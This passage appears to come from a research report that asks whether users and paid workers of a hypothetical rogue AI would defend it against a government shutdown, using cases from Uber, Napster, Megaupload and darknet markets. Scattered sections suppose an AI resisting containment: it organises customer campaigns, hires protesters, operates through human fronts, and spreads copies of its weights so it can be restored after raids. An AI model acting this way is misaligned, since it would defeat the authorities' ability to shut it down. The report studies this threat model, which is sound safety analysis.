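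Customers also have to vote where the service is regulated. Culpepper and Thelen note that city politicians have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber, partly because Uber's passengers are local voters and Airbnb's guests live elsewhere. A rogue AI selling translation or software over the internet would have customers scattered around the world, like Airbnb's, and might have too few in any one country to worry the government there.

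Culpepper and Thelen developed their theory from a small number of prominent cases and acknowledge that platform power is too recent for a systematic test. They also expect platform power to work less well on courts and independent regulators. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but restricted internet service and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the service in 2016.

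### Growing before regulators act

Some companies plan for this kind of support from the beginning. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. They start trading where the law is unclear or unfavourable, grow quickly, and hope to be "too big to ban" by the time regulators respond. Uber sometimes cut its fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride, and it asked those passengers for help if regulators acted.

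When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him within a few days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and a temporary permit followed some weeks later. It is hard to tell how much the users achieved, because the lobbyists were working at the same time. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed an Uber petition in its first hour. TikTok later made a similar appeal to its American users.

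Barry and Pollman identify three characteristics that make a company's users a useful political force. The company can add users quickly and cheaply, is in regular contact with them, and appeals to a broad public. Broad appeal helps because it brings in both wealthy users, whose preferences American policy tends to follow, and poorer users, whose stories attract sympathy. A rogue AI that sold digital services could easily have the first two characteristics. It might also know more about its users than Uber does, particularly if they talked to it every day.

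The law would be a bigger obstacle. Barry and Pollman observe that companies take these risks more readily when the worst penalty is a fine. In some states, running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony, and the threat of prison has made mobile payment companies more cautious. Nobody can imprison an AI, but the people fronting for it would have good reason to fear prison.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favourable view of these companies and argues that their lawbreaking can create opportunities for democratic feedback. A rogue AI's defenders might likewise argue that its million customers had shown what they wanted. But when Uber won, the authorities could still grant the company a permit and revoke it. They couldn't license a rogue AI on those terms, because nobody could make it comply.

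### Cute cats and the Instagram block

People can also be drawn into a dispute because they lose something they use for fun. *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech* (Zuckerman, 2008) argued that activists are safer on popular websites than on specialist ones. Most people visit popular sites for entertainment, such as pictures of cats. If a government blocks a whole site to remove a few political posts, it annoys people who had no interest in politics, shows them that it is censoring the internet, and gives them a reason to learn how to get around the block.

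Zuckerman's examples include Tunisia, which blocked the video site DailyMotion after activists posted a film tracking the presidential jet. Bahrain blocked Google Maps after people used it to show how much land the royal family owned, but soon gave up the block. China has avoided much of the problem by allowing its own censored versions of popular sites, which give people entertainment without the political content. These cases illustrate the theory but don't measure how many people become angry or what they do about it.

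The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts measured some of this when China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from the mainland needed a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The average number of users in the sample each day fell by about 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376.

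Many of those who remained seem to have got a VPN because of the block. The app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone downloads in a day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users of one forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute, so people were helping one another without a company organising them.

A VPN also gave them access to everything else China had blocked. New Twitter accounts from the mainland increased more than sixfold on the day of the block, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including political ones, received about 160,000 extra views. Hobbs and Roberts checked whether the Hong Kong protests could explain the change. Twitter use on the mainland had not risen much in the first days of the protests, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram was still available.

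They call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from a backlash, because people wanted to keep using Instagram and came across political material afterwards. The new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes at first, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter in the week after the block. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of them discussed his death as would be expected from a normal week's new users, so each was about half as likely as usual to mention him. According to an interview published by the Open Technology Fund, there was little political discussion on Chinese Instagram before or after the block.

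The study is therefore better evidence that users will evade a block than that they will protest against it. Its counts of Instagram users include only people who tagged their location, although the download rankings and Wikipedia views don't have that limitation. The setting also matters, because protest is dangerous in China but using a VPN usually went unpunished. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, substitutes are poor and the risk of punishment is low. If a government blocked a rogue AI service that people used every day, many might look for another way to reach it without ever contacting a politician.

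### Reasons to stay quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", when dissatisfied people leave, and "voice", when they complain. Leaving is usually easier, and many users of the music-sharing service Napster moved to other services. Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality, who are the likeliest to campaign, may leave first. Customers of a rogue AI's translation service could switch to a competitor in minutes, but holders of its token could exit only if they found a buyer before the price collapsed.

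Gains from an illegal service are also awkward to defend in public. A worker who tells a reporter how much the AI pays may be admitting to undeclared income, and a front who leads a protest risks having the police examine the accounts. The people with the most money at stake would be the natural organisers under Olson's theory, but they would often be in the most legal danger and may be the first to deny any connection.

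People who benefit from a rogue AI could still defend it in the name of another cause. Barry and Pollman describe how ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a proposal to legalise marijuana in Ohio and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. The campaign failed, but it shows that people will openly defend an illegal trade if they can present their cause as legal reform. A rogue AI's beneficiaries might similarly talk about jobs, privacy or the rights of small businesses.

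People who benefit from a rogue AI service would also lack the staff that a company provides. Airbnb ran an $8.4 million campaign to defeat a limit on short-term rentals in San Francisco, in which over 2,000 volunteers knocked on more than 285,000 doors. A company can also negotiate. Amazon dropped a campaign against a Californian sales tax law after legislators agreed to delay collection for a year. A rogue AI has no representative who could make such a deal and be held to it, so even a sympathetic politician would struggle to find a compromise. A front company could hire lobbyists, but only while its connection to the AI remained secret.

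### Could the AI organise its own defenders?

An AI could do much of the office work of a campaign. It could write to every customer in their own language, find out who represents them, draft a different letter for each one and remind those who hadn't sent theirs. Uber's app did a simpler version of this with a petition button. Culpepper and Thelen note that the app helped solve its passengers' collective action problem by making it almost effortless to object. An AI would reduce the effort further, and it could look for the users most willing to do more.

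A rogue AI could also supply Olson's selective incentives. Uber offered free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at New York's City Hall. A rogue AI could give campaigners a discount or threaten to stop hiring workers who refused to help. It could even hire protesters, although many of them might take the money and not turn up. At $25 a person, the median offer Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman, 1,000 protesters would cost $25,000, or a quarter of the monthly revenue of the invented AI business in the previous section.

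These methods are better at producing signs of support than actual support. India's telecoms regulator dismissed Facebook users' messages as a template, though real people had sent them. Officials would trust letters even less if they knew the AI had written them, and some might treat the campaign as evidence that the AI was manipulating people and needed to be stopped sooner. If the AI had kept its role secret, it would also have to explain to customers why their translation service was asking them to oppose a security operation.

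The AI would also have to prepare its customers before a shutdown, by giving them a way to contact one another and persuading at least a few to lead. An app can send an appeal only while it is working, and containment might cut the AI off from its customers before they knew anything was wrong. Customers who could meet and raise money without the AI could keep campaigning after a shutdown, but they could also decide to stop defending it.

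## What did users do after Napster and Megaupload were shut down?

Courts and police have closed several file-sharing sites while tens of millions of people were still using them. Most users moved to another site, often within days, rather than protest, and the few who campaigned rarely got what they wanted. Sweden came closest to an exception, where a police raid helped a new party enter the European Parliament. Nearly all the users got free entertainment rather than an income, so they resemble a rogue AI's customers more than its paid workers.

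### Napster, 2000 to 2001

Napster, which the student Shawn Fanning released in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Users searched an index on the company's servers, which listed who was online and what songs they had, then downloaded the songs directly from strangers. The company couldn't delete anyone's music, but it could switch off the index, and without the index the program was useless.

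The major record labels sued Napster in December 1999. The first big clash with users came the following spring, after the band Metallica gave Napster a list of 335,435 accounts that had shared its songs and Napster blocked most of them. About 30,000 of the account holders objected that Metallica had misidentified them. Under American copyright law, the band then had to sue them or see their accounts restored. Objecting was free and took a few minutes, but fewer than one in ten of the blocked users did so. Others probably signed up again under a new name.

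On 26 July 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop its users from trading the labels' songs, which would in practice have closed it. She found that its estimated 20 million users came to download copyrighted music (Townley, *Court Nixes Napster*, 2000). The order was due to take effect at midnight on Friday 28 July, once the labels had posted a $5 million bond (ABC News, *Napster Shut Down*, 2000).

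Users spent the two days downloading. Linux Today's *Napster ruling creates MP3 frenzy* reports that one monitoring firm counted four times as many downloads as usual, and that a smaller rival, File Navigator, had ten times its normal traffic. An appeals court suspended the order on the Friday. By then the publicity had made Napster bigger. Cybercultural's *2000* reports that it had around 22 million users by the end of the month and that its servers were under strain.

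Some angry users called for a boycott of the major labels. Streaming Media's *Napster Urges CD Buying Spree* describes how Napster instead asked its users to buy CDs during a "Buy-cott Weekend" to show that file sharing helped sales. Neither had an obvious effect on the market. American CD shipments rose slightly in 2000, from about 939 million discs to 943 million, then fell to 882 million in 2001. The fall is poor evidence of a boycott, because people downloading albums instead of buying them would also have lowered sales.

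Napster also sought help from Congress. Its lawyers argued on appeal that Judge Patel had stretched copyright to cover a new technology, which the Supreme Court had left to Congress to do, HITS Daily Double reported. Hank Barry, the chief executive, had already appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 July 2000. After Napster lost the appeal in February 2001, it asked its users to write to their representatives and to come to Washington for a second hearing in April. Barry asked at that hearing for a compulsory licence, which would have let Napster carry any song in return for a fee set by law. The committee's chairman, Orrin Hatch, was fairly sympathetic, and two congressmen introduced a bill on online music that summer, but Congress didn't pass it.

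A new injunction on 5 March 2001 required Napster to block copyrighted songs. Users got round the filter by misspelling band names, and a rival service, Aimster, gave away a program that turned song titles into a kind of pig Latin. The filter still made Napster worse, and its audience fell from about 15 million in February to 12 million in March, according to HITS Daily Double's *Study Finds Napster Users Down by 3 Million*. At the start of July, Napster switched off file transfers to work on a better filter. It never switched them back on, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

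Napster's audience scattered. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* reports that, among Americans at home, Napster lost 1,445,000 of its 4,073,000 visitors between late May and mid-July 2001. KaZaA, BearShare, Audiogalaxy and iMesh together gained 573,000, about 40% of that loss. This is only a rough guide to how many people switched, since one person could try all four and there were other programs. By August, people were downloading more files from Napster's successors than they ever had from Napster in a month. The research firm Webnoize estimated 3.05 billion downloads that month on the four largest successor networks, compared with 2.79 billion on Napster in February, its busiest month.

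Users' anger and their appeals to Congress didn't change what happened to Napster. The company gained seven months in July 2000 because appeal judges wanted to examine the legal questions, and they would probably have done the same if it had had a tenth of the users. Users did change the result for the record labels by switching to other programs. The labels won their case but faced more file sharing at the end of the summer than before it. Switching required no organisation, since each user only had to install another program.

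If customers of a rogue AI did the same, the danger would depend on where they went. A government would have little reason to mind if they moved to a lawful competitor, but the shutdown would have achieved much less if they moved to another copy of the same AI.

### The lawsuits against individual users

Napster's successors were harder to shut down. Some had no central index, and in others the users' computers did the indexing. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, therefore decided to sue users. It announced the plan in June 2003 and sued the first 261 people that September. One was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother settled for $2,000. The RIAA had sued or threatened about 35,000 people by December 2008, when it stopped suing people in large numbers.

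In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. But people who had just heard about the lawsuits had an obvious reason to lie. By February 2004, the estimated number of downloaders had risen again, from 18 million to 23 million.

Sudip Bhattacharjee, Ram Gopal and colleagues avoided that problem in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006) by observing what people shared. They tracked more than 2,000 users of file-sharing networks through a series of legal announcements and court rulings, and counted the songs each user made available before and after. Sharing fell, and people who had offered many files responded differently from those who had offered few, which makes sense because the RIAA had said it would pursue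 the heaviest sharers first. Plenty of music was still available. A network can lose many suppliers without running short, because one copy of a song can serve everyone who wants it.

The study couldn't follow people who moved to a network the researchers weren't watching. *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* (2004), by Thomas Karagiannis and colleagues, examined traffic on a large internet backbone link and found no decline in file sharing. Much of it had moved to newer programs that disguised their traffic, so older measurement methods missed it.

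The lawsuits produced some political resistance. Norm Coleman, a senator who admitted to having used Napster, held a hearing on them in September 2003, and the RIAA soon began sending people a warning letter before suing. Verizon, an internet provider with lawyers and its own reasons to object, slowed the labels' campaign more than the political resistance or the millions of file sharers did. It didn't want to hand over its customers' names on request, and in December 2003 it persuaded an appeals court that the labels had to file a lawsuit first.

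A government that threatened a rogue AI's customers might get a similar result, with fewer people using the service openly and a smaller, better-hidden group continuing to use it. Threats might work better on businesses, which have auditors, insurers and more to lose.

### Megaupload and the raid of January 2012

Megaupload was a "cyberlocker", a site where people stored large files and could give anyone a link to download them. Its owner was Kim Dotcom, a German-born businessman living in New Zealand. Other websites collected the links, so a film on Megaupload was about as easy to find as a clip on YouTube. Danaher and Smith (2014) note in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that Megaupload was once the thirteenth most visited site in the world, with about 4% of all internet traffic. According to the American indictment, it earned over $175 million from advertising and subscriptions, and it paid rewards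 to people who uploaded popular files.

The United States seized Megaupload on 19 January 2012, while police in New Zealand raided Dotcom's mansion. The day before, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites had gone dark in protest against two American copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart. The protest can't have prompted the case, because a grand jury had indicted Dotcom on 5 January, but many people took the seizure as a reply to it. The choice of day may have been careless. Megaupload closed when internet users were unusually angry about copyright.

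Within hours, the hacker movement Anonymous knocked the websites of the Justice Department, the FBI, the RIAA and Universal Music offline by flooding them with traffic. Anonymous claimed that more than 5,600 people took part. Some did so unknowingly, by clicking a link that made their browser join in. The sites were soon working again, but Megaupload stayed closed, and its users gained nothing from the public sympathy available to them. Congress shelved both copyright bills on 20 January, but it did so because of the blackout and the lobbying behind it.

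People who had stored their own files on Megaupload had the strongest grounds for complaint. According to the indictment, the site had 66.6 million registered users, 90% of whom had never stored anything there. That would still leave more than six million people who had, and some of their files were certainly lawful. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio for a living, lost the only remaining copies of his videos because his hard drive had failed days earlier. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took up his case, the government replied that it had finished with the servers and that Goodwin could take the matter up with the company hosting them, which was paying about $9,000 a day to keep them. Years later Goodwin was still asking the court for his videos. Meanwhile, a Dutch hosting company had wiped 630 of Megaupload's servers.

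A small business that kept its records with a rogue AI could end up in Goodwin's position. It would be a sympathetic plaintiff, and a court might listen, but only to a request for its own data. Goodwin's request for his data did not require Megaupload to reopen.

Dotcom has resisted for much longer than any of the users. New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2018 (DW, 2018, *Kim Dotcom loses extradition appeal*), and a minister ordered his surrender in August 2024. He lost again on 1 July 2026, while still on bail (Pal, 2026, *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand*). He has since applied to the Supreme Court for permission to appeal (Courts of New Zealand, 2026, *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police*). Two of his colleagues instead pleaded guilty in New Zealand, which probably earned them lighter sentences than an American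 court would have imposed (1News, 2025).

Fourteen years of litigation have kept Dotcom out of an American prison but didn't bring back Megaupload, because the authorities seized its servers on the first day. Courts protect people from extradition much more carefully than they protect websites. A rogue AI has no such rights to use for delay, but its human fronts do, and they could spend years in court whether the AI was already gone or still operating through other fronts.

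### Measuring what the closures did

Economists have used these closures as natural experiments because the sites closed suddenly, on dates known only to the police. They mainly studied film sales, but their results also show how many users gave up, how many switched and how long the disruption lasted.

Danaher and Smith obtained weekly digital sales and rentals from three major film studios in 12 countries. Megaupload closed in every country on the same day, but its popularity had varied widely. Nearly 17% of Spain's internet users had visited the site or its streaming partner, Megavideo, in December 2011, compared with under 2% in the United States. If the closure turned pirates into customers, sales should have grown most where Megaupload had been most popular, and they did. For each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited, weekly digital sales rose by a further 2.5% to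 3.3%. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. They repeated the analysis for the following winter, when no site of that size closed, and found no such effect.

The gain was substantial for the studios, but it came from very few users. The three studios made roughly 53,500 to 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week. Megaupload had about 24 million visitors in the 12 countries in the month before it closed, so this was roughly one extra purchase or rental a week for every 400 former visitors. The rest watched something else, pirated it elsewhere or bought it in a form the study didn't cover, such as a DVD. Much of the pattern also comes from four countries (France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico).

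*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that films previously available to pirates did worse in cinemas after Megaupload closed, by about two-thirds on average. The researchers collected weekend takings for 308 films in 14 countries and used archived pages from a linking site to work out which of the films had been on Megavideo. They then compared how the takings of those films and the others changed after the closure. Blockbusters gained compared with medium-sized releases, and films that opened on very few screens lost.

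Their explanation is word of mouth. Someone who watches a small film illegally may recommend it to a friend who pays to see it, while a blockbuster has an advertising budget and doesn't need such recommendations. This is plausible, but the estimates are very uncertain. Only about 5% of the observations date from after the closure, and the estimated loss for small films ranges from 4% to 98%. If Peukert and colleagues are right, some independent film-makers benefited from Megaupload without knowing it, and so had no reason to defend it. A rogue AI might also have many unwitting beneficiaries, such as a shop whose supplier uses the AI to keep prices low.

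The most detailed evidence on switching comes from Germany, where on 8 June 2011 police closed kino.to, a streaming site with 79% of the German market for unlicensed video. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used the complete 2011 browsing histories of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used kino.to. It compared the change in Germans' browsing after the closure with any change in the other three countries.

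Former kino.to users cut their visits to pirate sites by about 27%. If they had all given up instead of switching, the fall would have been closer to kino.to's share of the market. The drop was steepest in the first five weeks. By then, many had found alternatives. Those who had already used a second pirate site switched most readily. Across the whole German sample, visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5%, and visits to cinema websites, paid streaming services and Amazon's DVD pages did not rise significantly.

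News coverage of the closure also advertised piracy to people who had never used kino.to. About 46% of the articles that people in the sample read about the raid mentioned alternative sites. Those who had not used kino.to but clicked on an article about its closure then increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. This group had only 100 people, who may have been more curious than average to begin with, but Napster had grown in a similar way after the injunction. A government announcing the eradication of a rogue AI would have to describe the service, and some people would first learn of it from the announcement.

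Before the raid, kino.to dominated the market. Six months later, its old rival movie2k.to and a newcomer called kinoX.to each had about a third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that the next raid would therefore cost more and achieve less. Megaupload's closure affected its competitors differently, at least at first. Several, including Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, because the sites' owners feared arrest. That may partly explain why Danaher and Smith found a rise in sales while the German study didn't. A second rogue AI would have no owner to deter, but the people acting as its fronts might well be deterred.

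Allowing for how easily users switched, Aguiar and colleagues also estimated their loss at between 2 and 56 cents a week for each German internet user.

### When users became voters

Rick Falkvinge, an IT entrepreneur, founded the Pirate Party of Sweden on 1 January 2006 to scale back copyright and protect privacy. On 31 May that year, Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a site that helped people find files on one another's computers. The raid made the party famous, and its membership more than doubled within days. Several hundred people demonstrated in Stockholm. The Pirate Bay was back online in about three days, running from the Netherlands.

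The sympathy had faded by the general election that September, when the party won 34,918 votes, or 0.63%, short of the 4% it needed to enter parliament. Sweden was estimated at the time to have around a million file sharers. Even if all the party's voters were file sharers, about 96% of file sharers voted for someone else or didn't vote.

| Election | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish parliament, 2006 | 34,918 | 0.63% | 0 |
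| European Parliament, 2009 | 225,915 | 7.13% | 1, later 2 |
| Swedish parliament, 2010 | 38,491 | 0.65% | 0 |
| European Parliament, 2014 | 82,763 | 2.23% | 0 |
| Swedish parliament, 2014 | 26,515 | 0.43% | 0 |
| Swedish parliament, 2018 | 7,326 | 0.11% | 0 |

The party's breakthrough came in the European election of 7 June 2009, three years after the raid. By then file sharers had more to be angry about. In 2008 the Swedish parliament had let a military intelligence agency monitor internet traffic crossing the border. On 1 April 2009 a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers. On 17 April a court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay to a year in prison each, and the party's membership roughly tripled, to more than 40,000, in just over a week.

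Gissur Erlingsson and Mikael Persson's survey data in *The Swedish Pirate Party and the 2009 European Parliament Election* (2011) suggested that Pirate voters cared about the party's own issues, such as file sharing and personal privacy, rather than casting protest votes because they were fed up with politics in general. That makes Sweden the clearest known case of a service's users turning into a voting bloc, although the threat to their own privacy probably motivated them as much as the threat to the site.

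Voting for the party was also easier in a European election. Turnout was about 46%, and many Swedes consider European elections less important than national ones. In the national election fifteen months later, the party lost five-sixths of its voters. It lost both of its European seats in 2014. By then, legal streaming had removed much of the practical grievance, and larger parties had begun to talk about privacy too.

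The votes did little for The Pirate Bay. An appeals court shortened the prison sentences in 2010 but upheld the convictions and increased the damages. The site survived because its operators kept copies and could always find another host. One host was the Pirate Party, which supplied the site's internet connection from May 2010 until February 2013, when a film and music industry group threatened to sue. The party then passed the job to its sister parties in Norway and Spain. This help took only a handful of people and probably did more for the site than the 225,915 votes.

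New Zealand's Internet Party was a much less successful attempt. Dotcom founded it in 2014 and gave it about NZ$3.5 million, but he couldn't stand for parliament because he wasn't a citizen. He had a stronger grievance than most because an intelligence agency had spied on him unlawfully, for which the prime minister apologised in 2012. The party formed an alliance with Mana, a left-wing Māori party that already held one seat. Together they won 34,094 votes, or 1.42%, and Mana lost its seat. Mana alone had won 24,168 votes in 2011, so Dotcom's money and fame added about 10,000 at most. He said on election night that his name had been "poison". The Internet Party stood alone in 2017 and received 499 votes.

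The Swedish party was started by activists who would have existed without The Pirate Bay, and it defended something that millions of people did at home. The Internet Party looked like a way to fund a rich man's defence, and it appeared two years after Megaupload's users had gone elsewhere. A party funded by a rogue AI would look even more self-interested once anyone traced the money. A party of people who already disliked the government's powers over the internet, and who took up the AI's cause as an example, could do better.

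### How far the comparison carries

Copyright infringement does mild harm, and economists disagree about how much. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf found in 2007 that file sharing had no measurable effect on record sales. Other economists criticized their method, and most later studies have found some harm. But nobody thought Napster endangered lives, so a politician could side with its users at little risk. Few politicians would do the same for a system that security agencies called a threat to life, unless the agencies' evidence was secret or experts disagreed about it in public. The weak political support for Napster and Megaupload is therefore a fairly strong sign that a rogue AI's customers would also struggle to win support. The Pirate Party's result in Sweden is a weaker sign that they could succeed, since its voters were defending something that many Swedes considered harmless.

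File sharers also didn't need any one service to keep running. When Napster closed, its users lost a way of searching for songs, but they kept the ones they had downloaded and could share them through other programs. People who bought translations from a rogue AI would be in much the same position, since they would keep the translations and could find another translator. People who received a monthly wage from the AI, owned its token or felt attached to it couldn't preserve those benefits by copying a file, so they would have more reason to fight a shutdown than file sharers did.

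Megaupload paid rewards to its uploaders, which was the closest that file sharing came to putting users on a payroll. These uploaders had money at stake and knew how the site worked, but they do not seem to have campaigned against the shutdown after the raid. Speaking up would have meant admitting to the offence in the indictment.

The comparison with file sharing would be much closer if an AI gave its users copies of itself. People could store and share its weights like any other files and put them back online after a raid, much as The Pirate Bay's operators restored their site in three days. Napster's millions of users couldn't have restored the service, because the company had the only index and obeyed the judge.

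## Why do darknet markets keep their users after police raids?

A police raid usually closes a darknet market for good, but the wider trade keeps most of the market's users because buyers and sellers move to other sites, much as Napster's users moved to KaZaA. Hardly anyone campaigns for a closed market to reopen. In some ways, darknet users resemble a rogue AI's beneficiaries more than file sharers did, since the sellers earn money from the markets and everybody knows the site could vanish at any time.

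### How a darknet market works

A darknet market looks much like eBay, except that most of the products are illegal drugs. The site runs on Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of computers so that neither the visitor nor the site can see the other's internet address. Buyers pay in a cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, which they can send without giving a name, although investigators can often trace payments through Bitcoin's public ledger. The seller, or vendor, sends the drugs by ordinary post.

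Buyers and vendors can't sue each other, so they need some other protection against fraud. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who wants to buy something from Bob. She pays Oscar, who runs the market, and Oscar tells Bob to post the parcel. Once Alice confirms it has arrived, Oscar releases the money to Bob. If Alice and Bob disagree, Oscar decides who gets the money. This arrangement is called escrow. Alice then leaves a review, which helps other buyers judge whether Bob is honest.

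Escrow protects Alice from Bob but leaves both of them exposed to Oscar, who can shut the site and keep everyone's money. Users call this an exit scam, and it is more common than a raid. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 closures, of which 12 were exit scams, nine were raids and three were voluntary. Some markets offer a safer form of escrow, in which any two of the three parties can release the money. The market Evolution claimed to offer this, but the feature didn't work properly and few people used it. In March 2015 Evolution's operators disappeared with the escrow money.

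### Loyalty to a site, a vendor or the trade

Reviews mostly create loyalty to the vendor. A buyer who has received good drugs from Bob several times has a reason to go back to him, and Bob can take his reputation to another site by using the same name and PGP key. PGP is an encryption program, and only the person who holds the private half of a key can sign messages with it, so old customers can check that the Bob on the new site is the same vendor. For several years, a search engine called Grams let buyers look up a vendor's record across markets.

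Users have weaker ties to the site. They may have money in escrow, and vendors have reviews there, but the main attraction of a big market is that everyone else uses it. Soska and Christin found that markets either grew quickly or never took off. Once a big market closes, that attraction disappears, and users only have to work out where the others are going. A familiar name may help a successor, but not reliably. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (Waldner and Moeller, 2024) studied 83 vendors and found that they rejected Flugsvamp 4, the successor to the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0, after the older market closed.

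People also become attached to darknet trade as a whole, partly because the first purchase is the hardest. Someone who has learned to use Tor, Bitcoin and PGP can try a second market in minutes.

Few vendors depended on the markets for a living. Soska and Christin linked 29,258 vendor accounts to 9,386 sellers. About 70% of those sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, and about 2% sold more than $100,000. The top 1%, or roughly 94 people, made 51.5% of all sales. A rogue AI's payroll might well be as uneven. By Olson's theory, the top sellers were few enough and had enough at stake to organise, but they seem to have protected themselves by selling on several sites instead.

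### Silk Road, 2013

Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in early 2011. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, examined over 24,400 items on sale there. By the summer of 2013, the market had about 1,400 sellers and sales of around $300,000 a day. Its total sales are often exaggerated. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) gives more than $1.2 billion, but American prosecutors had revised their estimate to $214 million by the time of the founder's trial. The higher figure comes from valuing old payments at a later, much higher Bitcoin price.

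The FBI arrested Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, on 1 October 2013 and closed the site the next day, seizing the money it held in escrow. Users moved to two existing rivals, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace. In six weeks, the number of dealers doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep. Both rivals closed by early December, and Sheep's administrator vanished with a reported $100 million of users' money.

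About five weeks after the raid, some former Silk Road administrators and vendors opened Silk Road 2.0. Its staff included an undercover agent. This was the closest Silk Road's users came to defending the site, and it took a small group of people who had technical skills and stood to earn a commission, while other users only had to sign up.

Soska and Christin estimated sales by collecting reviews from 16 markets and matching each one to the price of the item. By late January 2014, less than four months after the raid, total sales were far above their level before it. They have no sales figures for Sheep and a gap in their data around the raid, so they can't say exactly when sales recovered. Their estimates were close to the figures in the court records and leaked vendor page they could check them against.

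The raid evidently worried users, but they kept buying and changed what they ordered. Cannabis rose to as much as half of sales after this and later shocks, perhaps because the penalties for it are lighter. The mix of purchases took two or three months to return to normal.

### Operation Onymous, 2014

On 5 November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries launched Operation Onymous. They arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2.0, Cloud Nine and Hydra (not the large Russian market of the same name). Two of the biggest markets, Agora and Evolution, survived.

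Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five of these markets for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it, using reviews to estimate sales. Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets the police hadn't touched, then rose well above their previous level. Prices hardly changed, although economists usually expect a crackdown to raise them because dealers want more money for taking more risk. The dealers who stayed may have feared losing customers to one another. Buyers became more cautious and concentrated their orders on fewer dealers.

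The results for dealers look quite different. Only 6% of those who had sold exclusively on the closed markets were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after twelve weeks. Among dealers who already sold on both closed and surviving markets, 86% were still active after four weeks. The raid may not have scared the first group out of business, because the researchers could follow dealers only by name, and a dealer who opened an account under another name looked the same as one who had quit. Some may also have moved to a smaller market or gone back to selling in person.

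*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers more sites, with almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. It finds that the number of vendor names fell by 627 after Onymous, an operation by 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution's exit scam. Evolution's operators stole from vendors who trusted them, while most vendors on the sites closed by Onymous lost a shop and perhaps a few weeks' income.

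Researchers also disagree about whether publicity from crackdowns increases sales. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked news coverage of the early crackdowns to higher sales, which would fit what happened with Napster and kino.to. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that fewer new dealers joined after Onymous, and they couldn't tell whether the later rise in sales came from publicity or from growth already under way.

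### AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017

By 2017 AlphaBay was the largest market, with 40,000 vendors and over 200,000 customers according to the US government. Dutch police had found the servers of Hansa, a much smaller market, after a tip. In June 2017 they took over the site while German police arrested its two administrators. The Dutch police copied the market to their own servers and secretly ran it for 27 days.

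The police changed Hansa's code but not its appearance. They turned off the automatic encryption of users' messages so that they could read delivery addresses. They also stopped the site from removing location data from vendors' photographs, then staged a fault that deleted the pictures so that vendors would upload them again. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that the police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. At that rate, about 27,000 deals, most of them for drugs, went through a website run by the police. A government that secretly kept a rogue AI's front company open would likewise be supplying the service it wanted to stop.

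The FBI closed AlphaBay on 5 July without announcing it. AlphaBay's users didn't know whether the cause was a raid, a technical fault or an exit scam, and many went to Hansa. The police had relied on users moving to another market, as they had after earlier closures. Europol's director later said that new registrations at Hansa had risen eightfold. On 20 July the two agencies revealed what they had done and closed Hansa as well.

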